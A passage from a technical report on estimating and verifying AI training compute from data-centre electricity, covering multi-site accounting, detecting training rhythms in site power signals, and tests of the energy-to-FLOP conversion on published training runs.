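When a run spans several sites, the analyst has to find its share of each site's electricity, convert each share to FLOPs, and add the results. Adding the kilowatt-hours first would cause errors if the sites have different chips. Suppose a run uses 108 GWh at a site with H100s and 108 GWh at a site with B200s. Under the assumptions of the 100 MW example, the H100 site supplies 1.2×10^26 FLOPs. A B200 does about 1.6 times as many BF16 operations per joule as an H100, so the B200 site supplies about 1.9×10^26 FLOPs if nothing else differs. The total is just over 3×10^26, whereas treating all 216 GWh as H100 energy would give 2.4×10^26.

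Independent errors at different sites partly cancel. If two equal sites each have a 20% error, the total is typically off by 14%. A wrong assumption about MFU wouldn't cancel, because it would shift both estimates in the same direction.

Overlooking a site is a bigger risk. If a training run used three sites equally and the analyst knows of only two, the estimate will be a third too low, even with accurate meters. The developer may be the only party with the full list. The run may also have used the sites at different times, so an analyst would need dates for each stage as well as locations.

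### Which activities count toward a run

Even with a perfect record of every job, someone has to decide which jobs count as part of the training run. The table divides the example site's 216 GWh into invented shares and uses the same ratio of FLOPs to energy for each.

| Activity | Share of energy | Estimate if this and all earlier rows count |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 35% | 0.85×10^26 FLOPs |
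| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 15% | 1.2×10^26 |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | 10% | 1.5×10^26 |
| Failed runs, discarded experiments and evaluations | 10% | 1.7×10^26 |
| Customers' requests | 20% | not part of the run |
| Idle machines | 10% | not part of the run |

The choice of boundary doubles the estimate and determines whether the model passes California's threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. Pretraining alone stays below the threshold, but California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but doesn't require counting discarded experiments or evaluations.

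The later rows probably overstate the compute. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data involve generating a lot of text, which usually takes more electricity per operation than pretraining. If the work in the second row yielded half as many FLOPs per kilowatt-hour, the running total would be about 1.04×10^26 FLOPs, barely above California's threshold.

ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), a final draft from a European standards body, cover early trials, data preparation and testing as well as training, but require training to be reported separately. They allow users of shared infrastructure to divide its impact by energy or by time. They also divide the impact of pretraining a large model among the models that developers derive from it. The energy assigned to the original model can therefore fall as more developers build on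 it, even though its training FLOPs stay the same.

The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, combines development, training and deployment in a single carbon score for providers, which wouldn't isolate training either. Coalition for Sustainable AI acknowledges that failed and unfinished runs are hard to assign to any one system. It recommends that operators count shared impacts anyway and document their assumptions. That is sensible for measuring environmental damage, but an analyst who treated the resulting kilowatt-hours as training energy would overestimate the compute.

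The planned IEEE P7100 standard, *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, will include methods to separate AI computing from general-purpose computing, such as ordinary cloud services, according to its project description. The G7 French Presidency adds that this includes AI work on shared infrastructure. Such methods could remove web hosting from a site's total, but neither description mentions separating one training run from another or from customer inference. The proposed indicator of FLOPs per job may be more useful, because an operator would need records of individual jobs to report it. The coalition has tentatively scheduled the standard for 2026.

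### Easy and hopeless arrangements

A site's electricity is easiest to divide when a run has its own building, or a hall with its own meter, for known dates. This is still manageable when the run uses most of a shared site's electricity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates sites where the main run gets 90% of the peak power used for AI work and eight smaller jobs split the rest. With a share that large, errors in the figures for the other jobs would barely affect the result.

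At a site with a few steady users, a verifier could ask the operator to pause the run for an hour and watch the site meter. The drop would show most but not all of the run's power, because paused servers still draw idle power. A server like the one at Brookhaven would fall from 8.4 kW to 1.86 kW, so the drop would be about 78% of its draw. The test would fail at a site like the one Majumder and colleagues simulated, where queued jobs would take over the freed GPUs.

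An analyst who has only the site meters cannot estimate the electricity used by a small run spread across several cloud providers, on GPUs shared with other customers. The run might be 1% of each site's electricity, so even a 1% error in the other loads would be as large as the run itself. The analyst could learn how much computing time the run used only from the providers' job records, which would make the meter readings largely unnecessary.

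## Recognizing training in a site's power signal

A large training run makes thousands of chips work and pause together, so the site's power rises and falls with them. A meter that takes frequent readings might therefore show what kind of work the chips did, which an energy total doesn't. The pattern can show when training took place, even at a site that also does other work.

### Why training has a rhythm

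A training run repeats the same cycle, called an iteration, up to millions of times. Each GPU first runs the forward and backward passes on its share of the data, which draws a lot of power. The GPUs then exchange results, and power falls because their arithmetic units are mostly idle. For a large model, the cycle takes about a second.

Estimates of the drop vary widely. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks, describes an H100's power falling by 80% within milliseconds, so a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a drop of only about 30%, based on published measurements. The size of the drop probably depends largely on the software, since Ardestani and colleagues attribute power swings to communication that doesn't overlap with computation. At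 the 100 MW example site, about 79,000 H100s drawing 700 W each would produce a swing of 17 MW with a 30% drop and 44 MW with an 80% drop.

A single GPU hardly shows this rhythm because it has no other GPUs to wait for. One busy A100 drew about 370 W, and the training cycle changed that by only a few watts.

Inference has no such steady cycle. In *AI Load Dynamics*, Li and Li (2025) used an oscilloscope to measure the current of an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, in a computer running a language model. The current rose to a high level within 200 milliseconds of a request and fell back to nearly idle once the request was complete. Power also changes within a request. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded very different power patterns on an AMD GPU between processing a prompt and generating the answer. A busy server handles many requests at different stages and keeps adding new ones,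 so the combined power is irregular.

### How the tracker follows a drifting rhythm

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham develop a way to find the training rhythm in readings from a site meter. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, so a test for one exact frequency soon loses the signal. Each iteration lasts until the slowest GPU finishes, and an overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours.

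Their tracker divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). It then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score:

score = (sum of contrasts − sum of jumps) ÷ number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the oscillation's strength at the chosen frequency to the median strength in that frame. A jump is the change in frequency from one frame to the next, counted in steps of 0.0625 Hz. A training rhythm scores well because it stands out in every frame and its frequency changes slowly. The best path through irregular power has to include weak frequencies or large jumps. The search uses the Viterbi algorithm, which was already used to track signals in sonar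 and gravitational-wave research.

The researchers tested the tracker on simulated power data. They generated 200 recordings in which training was a site's main workload and 200 in which inference was. Both sets also included several small training and fine-tuning jobs. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of the inference recordings would exceed it.

The tracker detected every training run when the rhythm's typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% when it was 1.5 Hz. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift but only 23% at 0.4 Hz. A benchmark test given the average spectrum of each kind of simulated workload detected every run, so the tracker had little room for improvement.

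At a 1% false-alarm rate, an inference site would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. The researchers therefore also tested a rule that combines recordings. Each recording gets a value p, which is approximately the share of 5,000 simulated inference recordings that score at least as high. The verifier calculates 1 ÷ (2√p) for each recording, multiplies the results, and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

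An average inference recording has a p of 0.5 and multiplies the total by 0.71, so the evidence for training shrinks. A recording that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days with inference as the main workload, this rule produced three false alarms.

### The meter a verifier would need

The tracker needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The table shows how detection depends on these two settings.

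| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | nearly 100% |
| 2 | none | nearly 100% |
| 1 | none | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Averaging weakens the signal because each reading combines high and low power. For a smooth oscillation at frequency f and an averaging time τ, the fraction of the swing that survives is:

surviving fraction = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

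When power swings at 1 Hz, averaging over half a second preserves 64% of the swing. Averaging over a full second removes it because each reading then covers exactly one cycle.

The limit of two readings per second applies only to meters that don't filter out fast changes before recording. At that rate, any rhythm faster than 1 Hz shows up in the data as a slower one, which the tracker can still find. Meters that filter out fast changes would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the tracker's whole range.

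Existing meters are often too slow, especially utility meters. The power supplies in Meta's racks measure ten times a second, but Ardestani and colleagues report that the supplies average their readings over one second and that the monitoring system collects the result only every few seconds. The verifier would therefore probably have to install its own meter. That meter wouldn't need to be especially accurate, because the tracker uses changes in power rather than the average level. In the simulations, the oscillations from the site's own workloads were far larger than the meter's random errors.

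The electrical equipment between the chips and the meter also affects detection. When it blocked at least 90% of the power swing near 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. Blocking half of the swing had almost no effect.

### Simulated data and false alarms

All the facility data in these tests were simulated, so the detection rates are predictions about real sites. The training model is adapted from one by Ko and Zhu, who could compare theirs only qualitatively with public power traces because data-center operators keep detailed measurements private. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also reports a lack of real-world data on these fluctuations and uses three representative patterns instead. Kimpson, Baker and Graham built the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements, so it has weaker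 support than the training model. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the tracker will produce more false alarms.

The evidence that this rhythm exists at real sites is stronger. Ardestani and colleagues observed training pulses in the power draw of a large Meta cluster. They report that power swings add up across a data center when most of its GPUs work on one pretraining job. Peaks on different GPUs can be milliseconds apart, which is too little to blur a cycle lasting about a second.

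However, a steady rhythm doesn't prove that a site is training a model. The researchers simulated five periodic workloads that produced no trained model, including a repeating non-AI program, inference requests arriving at regular intervals and a program that calculated parameter changes but never applied them. Three more elaborate detectors, each combining several features of the power data, all classified at least 97% of each workload's recordings as training.

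Ordinary inference could cause the same problem when a company runs a large batch of evaluations, because the GPUs may repeat the same operations in step. The hardware itself can also make power draw oscillate. One A100's power-management system produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the GPU's workload varied.

This hardware rhythm should matter less at a large site. Oscillations on separate GPUs are out of step, so their combined strength grows roughly with the square root of the number of GPUs, whereas the signal from synchronized training grows in direct proportion. With 79,000 GPUs, the hardware rhythm would be about 280 times weaker relative to training than on a single GPU. A verifier could also record a site's known rhythms in advance, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Some periodic programs are too slow to be mistaken for training. Jain and colleagues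 measured a materials simulation whose cycles of GPU activity each lasted tens of seconds.

### Recognizing training on individual GPUs

Researchers have tested recognition on real hardware only with individual GPUs or single servers. A probe on one GPU misses most of the site-wide rhythm but can pick up much faster changes. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, sampled at 10 MHz. The recordings covered 17 language models doing inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads.

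A classifier first separated recordings of AI work from other recordings, then labeled the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time when tested on language models that were not in its training data.

Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step in which the GPU changes the model's parameters. The update moves a lot of data but involves little arithmetic, so power dips briefly. The classifier worked almost as well at about 39,000 samples per second, a 256th of the original rate, but that is still far faster than the site tracker needs. The result also comes from a single GPU running one workload at a time, and every training recording contained at least one complete update.

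Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to separate training from everything else using values that NVIDIA GPUs already report. They recorded nine of these values once a second, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and the amount of data entering and leaving the GPU. Their data covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier was 98.2% accurate. On undisguised work, it was at least 99% accurate on each GPU model even when it had been trained only on data from the other eight.

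One reading a second is too slow to show a one-second rhythm reliably, but this classifier had eight signals besides power. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to remain useful because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. This helps only if the verifier knows how many tokens the GPU processed, since a GPU could use a similar amount of energy to run inference on three times as many tokens.

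The classifier's false-positive rate was 3.06%. At a site with 79,000 GPUs all doing inference, it would wrongly flag about 2,400 of them as training at any given moment. A stricter threshold would reduce false positives but miss more training. The readings it uses, like others from the chip itself, would need protection against tampering.

#### Checking for undeclared work

Kimpson also used his 23.4 hours of H200 current recordings to test the signature method that Scher and Thiergart proposed, by checking whether a detector could tell when the GPU was doing something other than its declared work. He trained the detector only on recordings of declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). It scored each five-second window by how much the window differed from those recordings, and started an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold.

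The test day included 188 episodes of training in the middle of inference, each lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm record is limited evidence because the GPU was idle for all but about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but with so little data the true rate during text generation could be as high as about six an hour. The model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, and a real operator would have many more kinds of work to declare.

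An alarm means only that the work is undeclared. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran non-AI programs. The monitor also depends on a complete set of recordings. When Kimpson left out the recordings of prompt reading, it flagged all prompt reading as undeclared.

A more dangerous mistake was to leave idle periods out of the recordings used to train the detector but include them in those used to set the threshold. This raised the threshold so much that the detector missed all 188 training episodes. It also gave no false alarms, so a verifier would have seen no sign of the problem. A verifier can catch this mistake by running some known training and checking that the alarm goes off. The recordings should also cover several days, because a detector trained on recordings from one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

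Across these methods, disguising training can lower detection rates, but it usually costs the operator throughput or learning efficiency.

### What recognition adds to an energy reading

Recognizing training in the power signal can show when it ran. Suppose the 100 MW site has a clear training rhythm for 60 of its 90 days. If the verifier trusts that the tracker found all the training, it can exclude the other 30 days' energy, which lowers the estimate from 2.4×10^26 to 1.6×10^26 FLOPs. The dates could also help the verifier decide which part of a shared site's electricity to assign to the run.

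The rhythm of the power signal doesn't show how many FLOPs a training run used. At one iteration per second, 60 days of training contain about 5.2 million iterations. The run would total about 10^26 FLOPs, California's threshold, if each iteration takes 2×10^19, but only about 10^25 if each takes 2×10^18. The work in an iteration depends on the size of the model and the amount of data per iteration, and the rhythm doesn't reveal either. The size of the power swing isn't a reliable guide either, because it also depends on how much communication overlaps with computation.

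A verifier could learn more from the rhythm by comparing it with the operator's declaration. For example, a declared run on 10 trillion tokens, with 4 million tokens per iteration, should have needed 2.5 million iterations, or about 29 days at one per second. If the rhythm lasted 60 days, the verifier would have reason to ask about the other 31. The explanation could be innocent, such as a failed run or less data per iteration early in training.

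Some sites may also have permission to fine-tune models or train small ones, and the tracker would detect those jobs too. A verifier would need to know the size of each job to distinguish it from a prohibited run. The A100 measurements of β showed that energy readings constrain job size only weakly when the operator is dishonest.

### Power smoothing and batteries

Operators have ordinary engineering reasons to flatten the training rhythm. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) says that power swings can reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds and cause large changes in grid voltage. Ko and Zhu used computer models of two North American grids to study how a steady rhythm can amplify the grid's natural oscillations. According to *EasyRider*, some proposed data centers have already been rejected because of this instability. *Source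 Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites grid-connection rules that limit the size and frequency of such swings, so a site with a weak rhythm may simply be following the rules.

Software can smooth a data center's power draw by giving GPUs extra calculations when their power would otherwise fall. Ardestani and colleagues tested this at Meta with a program that can draw almost 800 W on each GB200 GPU and gives training priority on the chip. It removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw and slowed applications by less than 3%.

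These extra calculations also affect estimates of training compute because they are real hardware operations that contribute nothing to the model. Suppose GPUs compute for 70% of each cycle and their power normally drops by 30% for the rest. Filling the gaps completely would raise average power by about 10%. An analyst who used server power from an unsmoothed cluster would overestimate the compute by about 10%.

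Batteries and other energy storage can flatten the signal without extra calculations. They charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when the GPUs draw a lot. The rack power supply in *EasyRider* turns a sudden 80% drop in the rack's power into a gradual change in grid demand over tens of seconds. A site meter might then show no training rhythm.

A verifier could move its meter to the chips' side of the storage, where the power still rises and falls. It could also meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the verifier would need many more meters, and they would have to be inside the racks too. Moving the meter wouldn't help much against software smoothing, because the software makes the GPU's own power draw steadier.

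## Testing the method on runs with published energy and FLOPs

The most direct way to test the conversion is to estimate FLOPs from the published energy of a training run and compare the result with the developer's own FLOPs figure. The comparison is fair only if the two published figures come from separate sources, and they usually don't. Most developers calculated the energy from chip-hours after the run instead of metering it, so converting it back mostly recovers those chip-hours.

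### Energy calculated from chip-hours

The clearest case is Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta gives 30.84 million H100-hours at 700 W, the chip's rated power. Multiplying these gives 21.6 GWh. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) describes this as Meta's way of estimating the footprint of its Llama models. Dividing 21.6 GWh by 700 W therefore returns the same 30.84 million hours. At their BF16 peak, the chips could have done 1.1×10^26 FLOPs in that time, 2.9 times the actual 3.8×10^25. That ratio is the inverse of the run's average utilization, about 35%, and an analyst could calculate it from the hours without any energy figure.

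A meter would probably have shown more than the published 21.6 GWh, which covers the GPUs but leaves out CPUs, fans and everything else in the server. The heavily loaded H100 servers in Newkirk and colleagues' data averaged up to 76% of their 10.2 kW rating, or 0.97 kW per GPU. At that power, Meta's run would have used about 30 GWh before cooling. An analyst who mistook 21.6 GWh for a facility reading and applied the assumptions of the 100 MW example would estimate 2.4×10^25 FLOPs, which is 36% too low.

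Other developers have used the same approach. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first LLaMA models, multiplies GPU-hours by GPU power and PUE, and applies the same formula to two models from other teams, OPT and BLOOM, for comparison. *BLOOM* (2022) gives 433 MWh for training its 176-billion-parameter model. This matches about 1.08 million A100-hours at the chip's rated 400 W, so the figure also appears to be calculated.

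*Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, gives 6.74×10^24 FLOPs and 5 GWh for the 70-billion-parameter version. The 5 GWh is calculated for an idealized run of 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, assuming 560 W for each module (a GPU combined with a processor). The actual run took around 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime, which comes to only 3.4 GWh at the same power. The successor's report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), uses logged GPU-hours but still assumes 560 W, which gives 1.1 GWh for about 2 million GPU-hours of further training.

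Some energy figures depend on the FLOP count. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026) covers four Arabic language models, whose developers calculated the training budget from six operations per parameter per token and a typical speed of 100 TFLOP/s per GPU. The largest model accounts for 54% of the FLOPs and 55% of the energy, as expected when energy is calculated from FLOPs. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) also infers missing training times from FLOP counts.

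GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, seems to belong in the same group. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that training took 3.14×10^23 FLOPs and 1,287 MWh. It says OpenAI measured the total FLOPs, the PUE, and the speed and power of its V100s. It doesn't list the training time as measured, and the 14.8 days it reports is exactly how long 10,000 V100s would need for that many FLOPs at the measured speed. The energy is that time multiplied by the number of chips, the power per chip and the PUE. Working backward from the energy with the same values therefore returns 3.14×10^23 FLOPs, regardless of how much electricity the data center used.

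An earlier estimate for the same model shows how much such estimates depend on the assumed GPU speed. *Carbontracker* (2020) started from the same FLOP count but assumed the GPUs ran at their peak of 130 TFLOP/s. This gives about 670,000 GPU-hours, compared with 3.55 million at the speed OpenAI measured.

### Mismatched boundaries

Even careful sources are inconsistent about what an energy figure covers. *OLMo* (2024), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists Llama 2 7B at 74 MWh, while *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 81 MWh. The 74 MWh figure covers only the GPUs, and 81 MWh matches that figure multiplied by a PUE of 1.1.

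The second study's figures for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model are also inconsistent. The study lists 230 MWh of energy use, but the carbon emissions and water use in the same row both correspond to about 288 MWh. The data center's PUE of 1.12 may have been applied twice, which would produce this 25% difference. An analyst testing the method on that run would have to choose between the two energy figures.

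### Tests with measured chip power

Patterson and colleagues also make a better test possible, because they measured both speed and average power for four Google models trained on the same kind of chip, the TPU v3. The power figure includes each chip's share of the rest of the server. Dividing power by speed gives the energy per FLOP, excluding cooling.

| Model | Chip | Power per chip | Speed per chip | Energy per FLOP |
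|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard-600B | TPU v3 | 288 W | 48.0 TFLOP/s | 6.0 pJ |
| T5 | TPU v3 | 310 W | 45.6 TFLOP/s | 6.8 pJ |
| Meena | TPU v3 | 289 W | 42.3 TFLOP/s | 6.8 pJ |
| Switch Transformer | TPU v3 | 245 W | 34.4 TFLOP/s | 7.1 pJ |
| GPT-3 | V100 | 330 W | 24.6 TFLOP/s | 13.4 pJ |

A verifier who calibrates on T5 and then estimates the other models' FLOPs from their energy use would be within 1% for Meena, 5% too high for Switch Transformer and 12% too low for GShard. These are good results, especially since GShard and Switch Transformer are mixtures of experts, while T5 and Meena are not. However, all four models were trained by one company on one kind of chip.

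For GPT-3, the same calibration gives almost twice the true figure. The verifier couldn't have predicted this error from the chips' datasheets, which list nearly the same peak speed (125 TFLOP/s for the V100 and 123 for the TPU v3). The V100s achieved a much smaller fraction of their peak than the TPU v3s did.

#### Olmo on H100s

The best recent data come from the Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the power of H100s at least several times a second while training Olmo 3. To estimate the energy of the whole site, they multiplied the GPU energy by 1.74 to account for the rest of the IT equipment and by a PUE of 1.2, neither of which was measured during the run.

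Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, each pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model took an estimated 304 MWh and the 32-billion-parameter model 1,423 MWh. The study doesn't give FLOPs, but the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.5×10^23 and 1.15×10^24. A verifier who calibrated on the smaller model would estimate the larger one's compute to within about 2%, though the sizes are rounded, so the true error could be a few percentage points higher or lower. The assumed overheads don't affect this result because they are the same for both models.

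Without calibration, an analyst using the 1,423 MWh and the assumptions of the 100 MW example would estimate 1.6×10^24 FLOPs for the larger model, about 40% too high. Most of the error comes from utilization, which was about 31% instead of the assumed 40%. The rest comes from server power, which was about 1.13 kW per GPU under the study's assumptions, compared with 1.05 kW in the example.

A calibration can also go out of date. Morrison and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the same cluster as Olmo 3, logging GPU power on one server and extrapolating to the rest. With the same allowance for other equipment, training OLMo 2 used about 5.9 pJ per FLOP, compared with 4.3 pJ for Olmo 3. A verifier who calibrated on Olmo 3 would therefore overestimate the older model's compute by about a third, even though the developer, chips and model size were the same.

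The older run also shows how an estimate can be right by accident. Its published energy, 157 MWh, includes cooling but leaves out everything in the server except the GPUs. An analyst who treated it as a full facility reading and used the assumptions of the 100 MW example would get 1.8×10^23 FLOPs, 6% above the 1.7×10^23 implied by the model's size and training data. The missing electricity offsets an assumed utilization that is too high. Including the rest of the server's electricity would make the estimate 84% too high.

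#### Reinforcement learning

A calibration from pretraining does not work for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used an estimated 98 MWh for a version of the larger Olmo 3 model that reasons step by step before answering. GPUs that generated text for the model to learn from used 86 MWh. The GPUs that updated the model used the other 12 MWh and were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for that text.

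The updating GPUs processed about 18.7 billion tokens. If the generating GPUs produced the same number, the whole stage took roughly 5×10^21 FLOPs. Under the standard assumptions, 98 MWh would correspond to 1.1×10^23 FLOPs, more than 20 times as many. The generating GPUs may have produced text that the updating GPUs never used, but even if they produced five times as many tokens, the estimate would still be more than ten times too high.

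This error barely affects the total for Olmo 3, because reinforcement learning used only about 6% of the energy in that version's final training. It would matter much more for a model that used half of its training electricity on reinforcement learning.

#### An outside estimate that went wrong

Patterson and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by outside researchers to estimate how much energy Google had used in an automated search for a better model design. The researchers assumed that every trial in the search was full-sized, but Google had used small stand-in tasks. Their estimate was 18.7 times too high for a typical data center, and the error was larger for Google's more efficient ones.

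The mistake was about the chips' workload, and a better power figure wouldn't have revealed it. An analyst converting electricity to FLOPs could make the same mistake in reverse. The final Olmo 3 runs used an estimated 1.95 GWh, but experiments and failed runs used about another 8.3 GWh on the same cluster. Attributing the cluster's whole consumption to the finished models would overestimate their compute roughly fivefold.

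### Ceilings for six published runs

The next table gives a simple ceiling on each run's compute. It assumes a PUE of 1 and chips running constantly at their 16-bit peak speed. The power per chip is the value behind each published energy figure, except for OLMo 2, where it is 600 W, slightly less than its GPUs drew while training. The FLOPs for the two Olmo models come from their size and training data. The Apertus row assumes its modules have the same peak speed as an H100.

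| Run | Published energy | What the energy covers | Chip | Actual FLOPs | Ceiling | Ceiling ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 86 MWh | Servers and cooling | TPU v3 | 4.1×10^22 | 1.2×10^23 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 MWh | Servers and cooling | V100 | 3.1×10^23 | 1.8×10^24 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21,600 MWh | GPUs only | H100 | 3.8×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | 2.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 157 MWh | GPUs and cooling | H100 | 1.7×10^23 | 9.3×10^23 | 5.5 |
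| Apertus 70B | 5,000 MWh | GPU and processor modules | GH200 | 6.7×10^24 | 3.2×10^25 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,423 MWh | Servers and cooling | H100 | 1.15×10^24 | 4.5×10^24 | 3.9 |

Every ceiling is above the actual figure, but this is not evidence that the method works, because all six energy figures are based on the run's chip-hours, real or idealized, and no chip can exceed its peak speed. The ratios in the last column mainly reflect utilization. For GPT-3, a PUE of 1.10 divided by a utilization of 19.7% gives 5.6. For Apertus, using the actual run's 6 million GPU-hours instead of the idealized figure would lower the ratio from 4.7 to 3.2.

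The ratios are still a useful guide to how loose such a ceiling is. Across these six runs, the ceiling was three to six times the true compute, even though the calculation used the correct chip and power per chip.

### A cluster with monitored electricity

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) starts from electricity readings at Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with a section of 1,456 H100s. The study scales readings from the last 273 days of 2025 up to a full year. In the scaled-up year, the section's servers and storage used 8,512 MWh, and cooling and losses brought the total to 10,299 MWh, for a PUE of 1.21.

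These readings can test the first half of the conversion, from energy to accelerator-hours. At 1.05 kW per H100, 8,512 MWh corresponds to 8.1 million GPU-hours. The study reports about 11.4 million, so the estimate is 29% too low. Actual energy use, including storage, averaged only 0.75 kWh per GPU-hour of work.

One likely reason is that 1.05 kW is the maximum for one air-cooled server, whereas Jean Zay uses liquid cooling and runs many kinds of research jobs, some of which probably load the GPUs lightly. Another is that the study describes the 11.4 million hours as an annual budget at a given level of use, which is less precise than a log of every job. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons in which the electricity figure doesn't depend on the chip-hours.

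The second half of the conversion, from accelerator-hours to FLOPs, is harder to test there. Lucie 7B, a French-led open model, used 574,564 GPU-hours, about 5% of the section's annual total. Its share of the electricity would be about 520 MWh, but this estimate again comes from multiplying chip-hours by an average. The monitoring also began in April 2025, apparently after the run ended.

Léobet and colleagues don't report FLOPs. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a training corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, the usual rule gives about 10^23 FLOPs. That would mean a utilization below 5%, and the standard assumptions would overestimate the compute about sixfold. Utilization that low is unusual for a language model on H100s. Part of the explanation may be that the GPU-hours include more than the successful run, which a regulator with only the electricity reading couldn't detect.

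### MLPerf runs with measured power

MLPerf's power benchmarks avoid the circularity because the energy comes from power readings. MLCommons has received 1,841 submissions, which cover training and inference on systems that draw from microwatts to megawatts. Its rules call for measuring physical power with an analyzer where feasible. They count memory, storage, connections between chips and cooling as part of the system, because measuring the AI chips alone would miss too much of the power used.

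MLPerf prescribes standard workloads, so an analyst can separately calculate a run's FLOPs from the model and the amount of data it processed. Newkirk and colleagues used operation counts of this kind, and readings that Sustainable Metal Cloud took about every two seconds, to fit their model of server power.

The company's metered fine-tuning runs on 8 and 64 servers used the same chips for the same task, but the larger run used more than twice the energy for what was probably a similar amount of useful computation. A verifier who calibrated on the smaller run would therefore report about twice the true FLOPs for the larger one. The difference in scale alone causes this error, even with an honest operator.

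MLPerf runs are still a limited substitute for frontier training. Submitters tune them for speed, and the largest in Newkirk and colleagues' data used 512 GPUs. They are also too short to include the failures, restarts and software changes that occur over weeks of a large training run. The working group behind the power benchmark wants about ten times as many submissions, which would at least show how energy per FLOP varies between operators.

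### What EU documentation can add

The AI Act requires providers to document compute and energy figures, which could eventually supply many more test cases. But the two figures won't necessarily be independent, because the Act lets a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption base that figure on the computing resources it used. The provider can multiply its GPU-hours by a rated power, as Meta did, and submit the result.

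The cross-check between energy and FLOPs that Erben and colleagues propose is weaker if both numbers come from the same log of chip-hours, because they will agree even when the log is wrong. A regulator would need to know how the provider obtained the energy figure, where any meter was and what equipment it covered. The regulator could then use only metered figures in the cross-check.

Voluntary publication is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Morrison and colleagues noted in their OLMo 2 study that developers of proprietary models don't usually document energy use. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies with recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it allocated compute.

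### The missing test

None of these cases combines a large training run, an independent facility meter and an audited FLOP count. A proper test would need all three for the same dates. The meter's owner would record grid electricity and any on-site generation, and a second set of meters at the UPS outputs would separate the IT load from cooling. An auditor with access to the code and training records would count the model FLOPs and list repeated work, failed runs and other jobs separately.

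The people making the estimate should see only what a real verifier would see. They could publish a first range for the run's FLOPs from the electricity reading alone, then a narrower one after learning the chip model, the number format and the share of the site that the run used. The auditor would reveal the actual FLOPs only after both ranges were published, so the estimators could not adjust their assumptions to fit the answer. Comparing the ranges would show how much each disclosure narrows the estimate.

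The test would need several runs, because the results above vary widely with the kind of work. They would have to include at least an ordinary language model, a mixture-of-experts model, a run in FP8 and a stage of reinforcement learning. The test should also include two clusters with the same chips but different operators, to find out whether a calibration from one works for the other.

The Jean Zay supercomputer could host a small version of this test, since it already monitors the electricity use of its H100 section. At 40% utilization, the whole section could complete about 4.5×10^24 FLOPs in 90 days, a little under half of the EU threshold. Testing the method above that threshold would take a larger cluster. Most of those belong to companies, which would have to let an outsider install the meter and inspect the training records.

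## Why upper bounds are stronger than lower bounds

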